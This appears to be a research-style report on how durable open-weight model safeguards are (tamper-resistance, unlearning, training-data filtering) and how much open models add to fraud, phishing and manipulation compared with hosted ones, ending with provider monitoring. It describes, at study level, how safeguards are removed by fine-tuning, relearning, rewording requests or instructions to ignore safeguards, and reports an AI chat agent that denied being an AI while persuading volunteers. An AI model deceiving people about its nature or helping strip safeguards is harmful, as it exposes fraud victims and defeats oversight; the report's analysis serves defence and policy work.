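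The best-known version of this method, called TAR, helped a little in the Waterloo tests, lowering a Llama model's worst score by 0.12. But few people would choose to use the hardened model, because even before anyone had attacked it, it got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

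Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The results for one defence, Booster, show how a weak test can mislead. Booster cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately limited attack, but the defended model scored at least 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

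This pattern is common, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved research problems. People who invent defences often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best ones last for several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because the inventors train a model against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can study the finished defence and choose an attack outside that range.

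### Making a model forget

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of protecting its refusal to share it, an approach called unlearning. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model a little more on text about the dangerous subject, this time to disrupt what it has learned. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on that subject towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other subjects steady. The model then answers questions about the subject badly and most other questions about as well as before.

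However, the model usually loses little of what it learned. Earlier research suggests that late training of this kind changes the model only superficially and leaves its earlier abilities in place. A small amount of further training then restores them, much less than it would take to teach them from scratch.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a simple test of whether safeguards survive retraining. The researchers took models that others had made unlearn knowledge related to biological weapons, and trained them on the subject again. Once the researchers had tried enough training settings, they found that none of the well-known methods prevented the models from relearning it.

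Harmless training can also undo safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed a model's knowledge with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject. They then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles that weren't specifically about biology, and the protection quickly wore off. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to find dangerous text.

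Newer methods address parts of the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes one that full fine-tuning can also undo, but a developer can reapply its changes afterwards. That could help the travel company, which wants its safeguards back, but not stop a criminal, who won't reapply them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method meant to be harder to undo, and warns that people may mistake unlearning for a complete guarantee of safety.

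### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on all the text. For the others, a program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main round of training. Even with the classifier, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

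The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance when the test kept them from comparing the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not bring out the missing knowledge, because the models had never learned it.

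This is the strongest result for any model-level safeguard. It explains why the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls careful selection of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. But the models were weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the biology questions right, so the experiment can't show how filtering would work in a model with strong biology knowledge.

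A known weakness of filtering training data is that the model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself, though they point out that a person with the same search tool could also look up the answer, so the model might add little. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

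#### Is 300 million tokens a lot?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one retraining run of that length costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training text than paying for the run. The collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, together with its test questions and similar material on other subjects, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for the text an attacker would need.

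That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, studied models that learn from the sequences of proteins instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained versions without any proteins from viruses. These did worse on viral proteins and about as well on the rest. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the data or the models may also be necessary.

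#### Can filtering be made stronger?

Filters can remove individual tokens and leave the rest of each document in place. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and training models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead only reduced performance to that of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU.

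Rathi and Radford also found that, after the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. This answers a common worry about filtering, that a model can't learn to refuse dangerous questions if it lacks the knowledge to recognise them. The filtered model only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further and made the model worse at the unwanted subject throughout its main training. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data, then used some of them for one reversed training step after every 50 ordinary steps. Each reversed step made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered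 data.

| Defence, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the defence about 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, starting at about three times in the smallest model. Suppression slightly reduced general ability and had a somewhat larger effect on biology, the subject closest to medicine. But 2 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen novels. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams measured different things. A model can relearn how to predict the next word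 of a medical article more easily than it can relearn the answers to hard factual questions.

The largest model in the medical experiments had fewer than 2 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Ergo's. It isn't safe to extrapolate from those experiments to Ergo, especially because studies have found opposite effects of model size. Rathi and Radford found that the larger the model, the smaller the share of the original amount of training text an attacker needed to undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models.

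Filtering also withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate, removable module. The developer could then publish the model without the module and offer the complete version to vetted users as a hosted service. In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering the data. Training one model with removable modules also took a fifth as much compute as training five separately filtered models.

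In some subjects, harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly from useful knowledge. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the skills for attacking a computer system overlap heavily with those for defending one. Casper and colleagues list this problem as an open question and note that one attempt to filter data for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

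### Why these defences do little against fraud

Facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents and most users never need them, but persuasive writing is everywhere. When a fraudster poses as a pensioner's grandson, the message relies on affection, urgency and a believable reason for needing money, as do millions of honest messages between relatives. A model trained on none of these messages would also be unable to write a charity appeal or a polite reminder about an unpaid bill. The message is fraudulent because the sender isn't the pensioner's grandson, which no filter can detect from the wording.

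A developer could leave manuals for particular scams out of the training data, but a fraudster who knows the scam can describe it in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could likewise use a passage supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. In other teams' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test fraud, but a willingness to deceive looks more like a tendency than a body of facts, so filtering may not prevent it.

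Unlearning doesn't seem to help either. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes attempts to remove deceptive behaviour from open models, but ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples undid the unlearning. This is the closest test available, although it concerns deception by the model itself rather than scams written on request.

That leaves refusals as the main model-level safeguard against fraud, and they are the easiest to remove. They are also poorly suited to stopping fraud, because a fraudster can ask for a message from a grandson to his grandmother without mentioning the scam. How much criminals gain from a model that never refuses is a separate question.

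### One modified copy can serve many people

Most criminals couldn't retrain a language model, but they don't need to, because once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals, anyone can use the modified copy by typing ordinary requests. The person who made it can upload it, share it privately or sell access to it.

A safeguard may therefore protect nobody even if it defeats nearly everyone who tries to remove it, because one person who succeeds can share the modified model. If 5,000 people try and 999 in every 1,000 fail, about five will succeed. With a hosted model, each of the 5,000 would have to get past the provider's filters themselves.

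This sharing already happens. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Rambhatla worries that a capable model without its guardrails can do harm on a scale no single person could manage by hand.

Relying on a shared copy has drawbacks for criminals. A hub can delete it, a download from a stranger may contain malware, and the copy falls behind as newer models come out. These drawbacks do little to protect the pensioner, because writing a fraudulent message doesn't require the latest model.

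Making safeguards more expensive to remove may help more against rare, secretive attackers than against fraudsters. A group that wanted a biological weapon would have good reasons not to publish its modified model, so each such group might have to pay to remove the safeguards, and a bill of several million dollars could stop most of them. Someone who removed them for fraud could recover the same cost by selling access to many others.

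### What would show that a safeguard lasts

A safeguard that withstands one attack may still fail against another. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs put only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. Only a demanding test would justify confidence in a safeguard.

People who didn't build the defence should attack it, choosing their methods after they have seen it. They should try many settings for each attack, since several defences have looked strong only because the test used poor ones. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack on each of their small models. Attackers should also be free to combine methods, because retraining a model and giving it a relevant passage beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

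The model has to remain useful both before and after the attack. Nobody will adopt a defence that ruins the model, as TAR nearly did, and an attacker gains nothing if the attack ruins it. The model should also be about as large as the one the developer means to publish, because no one knows how results from small models carry over to larger ones.

A test of a safeguard should measure how much it costs to remove, including computing, data and expert time. The safeguard would be convincing if a well-funded outside team spent many times what a likely attacker could afford and the resulting model was still no better at the dangerous task than tools already available to anyone. If removing the safeguard costs more than that, an attacker would do better to use something else. Someone would have to repeat the test every year or so, because computing gets cheaper and more information becomes public.

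OpenAI did part of this with gpt-oss in 2025. Before publishing the model, it deliberately retrained the model to be harmful and reported that the result stayed below the company's own threshold for high capability. This was evidence that the model was too weak to be very dangerous, even without safeguards. It did not show that the safeguards would last, but evidence of weakness is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

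## How much do open models add to fraud and manipulation?

Open models so far seem to add little to written fraud beyond what criminals already get from hosted ones. The trials in which AI fooled the most people used hosted models, and people who have worked in scam compounds say they used ChatGPT. But nobody has measured the difference directly, and it could grow if hosted services became harder to misuse. Fake intimate images are an exception, because open models have made them much easier to produce.

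### Compared with what?

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, so it depends on which tools the release is compared with. Suppose a gang's fixed budget for fraudulent messages lets it reach 2,000 people without AI, 9,000 with a hosted model and 10,000 with an open one. If 0.5% of those people fall for the fraud, the gang finds 10 victims without AI, 45 with the hosted model and 50 with the open one. The open model therefore adds 40 victims compared with using no AI, and 5 compared with using the hosted model.

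The gang has 40 more victims with the open model than with no AI, but only 5 more than with the hosted model. The increase of 40 is the right measure of what AI has done to fraud, but a decision on whether developers may publish weights should use the increase of 5, because without open models the gang could still use a hosted one.

Two more comparisons, with equally invented numbers, show how far the result can move.

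| What the gang would use otherwise | People reached | Victims | Victims added by the new open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,000 | 10 | 40 |
| A hosted model whose provider notices nothing | 9,000 | 45 | 5 |
| A hosted model whose provider cuts the gang off partway | 4,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Last year's open model | 9,800 | 49 | 1 |

The marginal risk of open models depends partly on how well providers of hosted models police their customers. It also depends on the baseline. A regulator who compares each new open model only with last year's will approve every release if each adds just one victim to the previous total, even if together they add dozens.

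Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for this kind of analysis. Researchers should name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six were incomplete by this standard. The one on targeted phishing, for example, didn't consider existing defences such as spam filters and gave no evidence of added risk. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons with existing tools.

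When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves, their estimate of the marginal risk depended heavily on the kind of misuse. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, but that judgment is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on its own. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, and many open image models run on a phone, whereas the provider of a hosted model can block such requests. Criminals also use these images for blackmail, so open models have clearly added to this kind of manipulation.

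### Does a model without safeguards help a fraudster more?

Britain's AISI has run the most detailed test of how much language models help with fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to study three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money or share secrets. Each crime had one version for a lone criminal without technical skills, one for a lone criminal with them, and one for an organised group.

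The team divided each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for every stage. One set of questions stated the criminal purpose openly, and another asked for the same information under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a presentation on security. Some runs included standing instructions meant to override the model's safeguards. The team ran 20,088 different tests on 14 models, five times each.

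Experts helped write two six-point scales for scoring the answers. The first, "actionability", measures how ready the material is for use in a crime. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, and material the criminal could use immediately 4. Scores of 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out part of the crime themselves. The second scale, "information access", measures how far an answer goes beyond basic search results.

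The team used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers because there were so many. On a sample, it agreed with human experts about information access roughly as well as they agreed with each other, but somewhat less well about actionability.

Most answers were of little use to a criminal, with 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 for actionability and 67.5% scoring 1 or 2 for information access. Only 5.6% contained material rated ready to use or higher. A harmless pretext raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points, while the standing instructions made almost no difference.

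Two of the open-weight models, a Llama with 8 billion weights and a Mistral with 24 billion, had been fine-tuned to drop their safeguards. Their answers were ready for use 22.5% of the time, four times the overall rate. The gap was much smaller for information access, where 10.7% of their answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% overall. That fits the idea that removing refusals makes a model comply more often without adding to its knowledge. When the questions came with a harmless pretext, the altered Llama had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. But Mistral Medium, which had not been altered to drop its safeguards, had the highest score for information.

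The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a short summary of the study, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing guardrails. This group must include more than the two altered models, which gave only about one in fifteen of all the answers and, by a rough calculation, about a quarter of the ready-to-use ones. The study also left out the ordinary version of the altered Llama model, so it can't show how much of the altered version's score came from removing its safeguards.

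Mai and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may have given some of the high scores by mistake. When asked for realistic backstories for a romance scammer's dating profiles, one altered model advised the scammer to be honest and not invent a persona, yet the answer scored 4 for actionability.

The study's finding that models add little to a web search is an informed opinion, because experts judged from experience what a search would find and the study didn't measure the difference. The test also covered only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake pictures and video. The team didn't try sophisticated ways of getting round safeguards.

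Another problem is that the scales mostly measure advice and ready-made material. An established gang already knows how to run a romance scam, but it needs someone to write thousands of affectionate messages in good Spanish. A model can write them in response to requests that don't look criminal.

### What scam workers use

Interviews with people from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia confirm this. Criminal syndicates there hold trafficked workers and force them to befriend strangers online, then persuade the victims to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division, 87% of the roughly 300 people did nothing but find victims and win their trust through scripted text conversations.

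From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they reached it through software that hid their location. They used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

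That fear makes sense for a chatbot hosted in China but not for a model on the gang's own machines. Either the bosses didn't know the difference or they didn't think running their own model was worth the trouble, but either way the hosted service was good enough. The 34 insiders came through charities, survivor networks and the researchers' contacts, though, so they aren't a random sample of the trade. Their accounts also predate the current open models.

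The syndicates had not automated the whole scam. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its programming interface. Senior staff also kept the last step, taking the money, for themselves.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the workers' job by having 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two strangers. One was a human and the other was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both hosted models. The agent made typing mistakes, waited before replying and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four people).

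A difference of six people is weak evidence, and the two partners recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Even so, the agent built more trust than the humans did, and none of three popular content filters flagged its conversations as a scam. A single sentence of instruction made both hosted models hide that they were AI, so an open model would have saved a criminal very little effort.

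### Trials of AI-written phishing

Phishing messages try to get people to click a malicious link or give away a password. In the best-known trial, 12% of recipients clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to them. The rate was also 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote without human help, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). Kao explains in a summary that the AI agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this result also came from hosted models. The trial had only 101 participants in four groups, too few to show that AI exactly matches the experts, but the gap between tailored and ordinary emails is too large to be due to chance.

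AI matters here mainly because it is cheap. The same study estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written targeted phishing on 7,700 people. Personalising the emails multiplied the click rate by 2.4 and cost next to nothing, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an account by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved.

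If personalisation raised the invented gang's success rate by the same factor, from 0.5% to 1.2%, the gang would find 108 victims with the hosted model and 120 with the open one. Far more people would lose money, but the open model would account for only 12 of them. (A click isn't a loss, so the real effect would probably be smaller.)

Personal details can make a fraudulent email more convincing or more suspicious. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using facts about their jobs. Each extra level of detail raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%, but details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious. The workers knew that all the emails were fake, so the study measures how convincing the emails seemed, not how people would respond to them in a busy inbox.

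In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by several AI models to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom clicked a link. This is one of the few trials with separate results for open and hosted models.

| Developer of the model that wrote the emails | Weights | Emails sent | Successful emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open | 91 | 8 |
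| xAI (Grok) | Hosted only | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 40 | 0 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | Hosted only | 33 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Hosted only | 22 | 1 |

About 6% of the open models' emails succeeded, compared with about 3% of the hosted models' emails. With only 12 clicks, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the models from the two open developers had the highest and lowest success rates. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received emails written by people, so the 11% click rate among volunteers doesn't measure how much AI added.

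Heiding and Lermen also asked six models to write phishing messages, including a plea for money from a grandchild in trouble. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more styles of request. Two of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were hosted, so a fraudster refused by one hosted service could try another.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that both commercial and open models could write convincing phishing emails using ten posts from a stranger's Instagram page. Each email typically used only one or two true facts about the target, and the model invented the rest. People found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails collected from the internet. Rewording the request got past the commercial models' safeguards, so the attacker didn't have to retrain a model.

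#### Cloned voices

Phone scams are harder to study because researchers can't ethically trick people into revealing real secrets. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants instead played employees guarding invented company data while AI callers tried to get it out of them. People may protect a made-up password less carefully than their own.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a narrower experiment, in which people heard the same scam scripts read by humans and by synthetic voices and had to say which was which. The researchers conclude that the cues people use to recognise a real person are becoming less reliable as the technology improves. In earlier work they cite, listeners' accuracy was close to chance. But people who can't identify a synthetic voice may still avoid the scam, for example by ringing the relative back before sending money.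 Neither experiment compares open voice models with hosted ones. That comparison would be worth making, because a hosted service can require proof that the voice's owner has consented.

The trials leave little doubt that AI can deceive people cheaply, but they give no good reason to think open models are better at it than hosted ones.

### Servers that anyone can use

Open models create one opportunity for criminals that hosted services don't. People who run a model on their own machine sometimes leave it open to the internet, where a stranger can use it without an account. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days looking for exposed machines running Ollama, a popular program for running open models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can expose it by changing one setting.

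*Silent Brothers*, from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, reports 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly. The scans found 36% of the machines just once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the machines advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs.

At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a minimum because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the machines. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, they could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they saw, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. That percentage isn't comparable to the one in 870, since instructions can enable harm without switching off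 any safeguards. A scan for instructions also misses models whose weights someone has changed to remove refusals.

Neither figure is a count of crimes. The scan recorded which machines were reachable, which models they offered and how some were set up, but not what strangers asked them to do. Some owners switch off safeguards to write horror stories or test security, and a fraudster can use an ordinary model with ordinary instructions to translate a love letter for a romance scam.

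The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. One entry, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models. Although the entry acknowledges that the article describes no single incident, it files the study under harm that has already happened, so someone counting the list's entries would count this one as a crime.

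The exposed machines could still add to fraud. A gang that uses them pays nothing, and no provider watches for spam or fraud. SentinelLABS points out that the owner pays for the electricity and that messages sent through a home connection appear to come from an ordinary household. Most of the machines run small models, but fraud doesn't require a large one. If the cost of hosted models has kept scam compounds from automating, free computing removes part of that obstacle. Investigators could test this by setting up exposed machines as decoys and recording what strangers do with them.

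### What victims report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. Americans filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losing $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses that the centre recorded for all internet crime.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
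|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

The totals come from IC3 and the AI figures from PPC Land. Fake emergencies, including calls that use a clone of a relative's voice, accounted for just over $5 million of the AI losses.

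The FBI counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, and it warns that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The romance figure is the least believable. If the insiders are right that every worker uses ChatGPT, AI must have been involved in far more than 2% of romance losses, but a victim who received a well-written message had no reason to mention AI. The count could also be too high for some types of fraud, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the criminals had used none.

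beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group's figures for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so its AI-fraud estimate seems to allow for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that AI played a part.

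Even an exact total of losses involving AI wouldn't settle the argument about open weights. Many of these frauds would have happened without AI, and victims can't tell whether a message came from ChatGPT or a downloaded Llama. The FBI's figures compare AI with no AI, as in the first row of the invented gang's table, and don't cover the comparison in the second row.

### The case that release adds little

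Fraudsters can already get the help they need from hosted models, which translate and polish their messages and chat for them. A criminal who loses an account can open another or buy resold access. The scam workers used ChatGPT even though they could have used open models. Writing a believable message doesn't take a very capable model, so the next open model will hardly be more useful for this than the last one, and no law can recall the models already released. The altered Llama that scored highest in the British study has only 8 billion weights, few enough to run on an ordinary computer.

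Besides text, a fraud gang needs victims' contact details, fake investment sites, ways to launder money and people skilled enough to persuade victims to pay. One trafficking survivor said a copy of an investment site cost a little over $200. Banks, phone companies and police can disrupt payments and contact with victims, whichever model wrote the messages.

### The case that release adds much

People who worry more about open models can accept nearly all of this as a description of the recent past. Hosted models look like a good substitute for open ones because providers have been easy to fool. But providers are getting stricter, and Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. If providers became good at disrupting these networks, criminals would have a reason to move to open models, which nobody monitors, and the invented gang's open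 model would add 30 victims rather than 5. Better monitoring of hosted models would raise the marginal risk of open ones, even as it reduced fraud overall.

Cost could have the same effect. Insiders who said that forced labour was cheaper than a model were comparing it with the prices of hosted services. Competition drives down the price of open models, and at some point a syndicate will find it cheaper to run thousands of conversations on its own servers than to house and guard thousands of workers. The syndicate would also become harder to raid. Switching to models would free some people from the compounds but could expose many more to fraud.

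The two sides therefore disagree less about today's fraud than about what criminals will do next. On present evidence, the case that open models add little is the stronger one for text, because the few criminals whose tools are known chose hosted models and no trial shows that open models deceive people better. It is weaker for images, where hosted providers' refusals are a real obstacle that criminals can avoid by downloading a model. How long the case holds for text depends on prices and on how well providers detect fraud.

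### Records that would decide it

The most useful evidence is on criminals' own computers. Mai and colleagues observe that incident reports rarely specify which AI models were involved. Police could find out when they seize a scam operation's equipment. In December 2025, for example, the FBI and Indian investigators broke up a network near Delhi, and a new American strike force is targeting scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Burma.

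A computer seized from a fraud gang may hold a model's weights, and the file's fingerprint can show whether they match a developer's release or a known altered copy. Payment and login records show which hosted services the gang used. Chat logs can link a particular model to a particular victim and the money that person lost. Investigators should also record which tools the gang had tried and abandoned. A gang's move to an open model after losing its ChatGPT accounts is much stronger evidence of marginal risk than the presence of Llama on a hard drive.

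A few dozen investigated cases showing which AI models fraud gangs used would be more informative than another survey of what models can write. If most gangs used hosted accounts and kept them for months, restricting open weights would do little to reduce fraud. If gangs banned from hosted services switched to open models within days and contacted just as many people, open models would have made the bans largely ineffective. But police may catch users of hosted services more easily, since providers can hand over their records, so the cases could overrepresent those users. Investigators would have to publish every case, including those where they found no AI use, and explain how they located each gang.

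Researchers could meanwhile run the missing trial. They would give the same budget and task to teams using no AI, teams using a hosted model with its normal monitoring, and teams using an open model. They would then count how many consenting volunteers each team deceived. To reliably detect a difference between click rates of 3% and 6%, they would need about 750 volunteers for each model, several times as many as in Heiding and Lermen's whole study.

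## What monitoring can do for hosted and for open models

Monitoring lets the provider of a hosted model find some criminals and cut them off. OpenAI's reports from 2026 show that this works, but often late and sometimes only after a tip from another company. Nobody can monitor private copies of an open model this way, so the best defences against their misuse are at banks, phone networks and social media platforms, where the criminal's choice of model makes no difference.

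### How a hosted provider watches its customers

A provider can begin by checking who its customers are. It may ask for a phone number, a payment card or a passport, and refuse people in certain countries. These checks stop few determined criminals from signing up, but they help investigators later, because several accounts that share a card probably belong to one group. A banned gang also needs new details for each account it opens.

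OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian influence operators it exposed in October got in through VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from another country, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The ban still denies ChatGPT to Russians who obey it. Passport checks would be harder to evade, but they would exclude people without papers and leave the provider storing sensitive documents that could be stolen.

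Providers can also keep usage logs, which record what each account asked and what the model answered. Investigators search them for signs that people aren't who they claim to be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and mostly worked mainland office hours. Such logs also record what honest people ask about their health, marriages and employers. Staff may read them, a court may demand them and a hacker may steal them. A provider that promises a customer not to keep logs can't use them to detect misuse by that customer.

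Automatic filters score each message for signs of misuse and block those that score too high or send them to a human reviewer. They work well for plainly harmful requests, such as a demand for malware, but fraud rarely involves such obvious requests. In one scam described in the February report, people posing as lawyers mostly asked ChatGPT to translate their messages, as many honest users do.

A stricter filter would catch more fraudsters but also flag more honest users. Suppose a service has a million honest users and 1,000 fraudsters, and its filter flags 80% of the fraudsters and 0.5% of the honest users. It would flag 800 fraudsters and 5,000 honest users. If the provider blocks them all, most of the people it blocks will have done nothing wrong. If its staff check each case first, they will read the private conversations of 5,000 honest users.

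Rate limits cap how much one account can do in an hour or a day. With a cap of 200 messages a day, a gang that wants to send 10,000 a day needs 50 accounts. Each account costs money and gives investigators another chance to notice a payment card or phrase that several accounts share. The limits barely affect scam workers who type every message by hand, but they slow down honest customers with large jobs, such as a translator working on a book.

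Once investigators are confident enough, they ban the accounts, but the people behind them can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence campaign, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A mistaken ban can seriously damage an honest business. If its customer service runs on one provider's model, the service stops until somebody hears the appeal.

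Some honest work is almost impossible to tell from misuse. A security researcher testing a hospital's defences may send a model the same requests as someone attacking the hospital. With vetted access, the provider checks who such people are and what they are working on, then gives them abilities it withholds from the public, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. This favours people with a well-known employer over a talented student or a small charity, and it makes each approved account more valuable to steal. It may also keep the abilities from everyone else for only a few months, as happened when GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview.

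### What OpenAI caught in 2026

OpenAI's reports are a rare public record of these controls at work. The company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't see the ones it missed.

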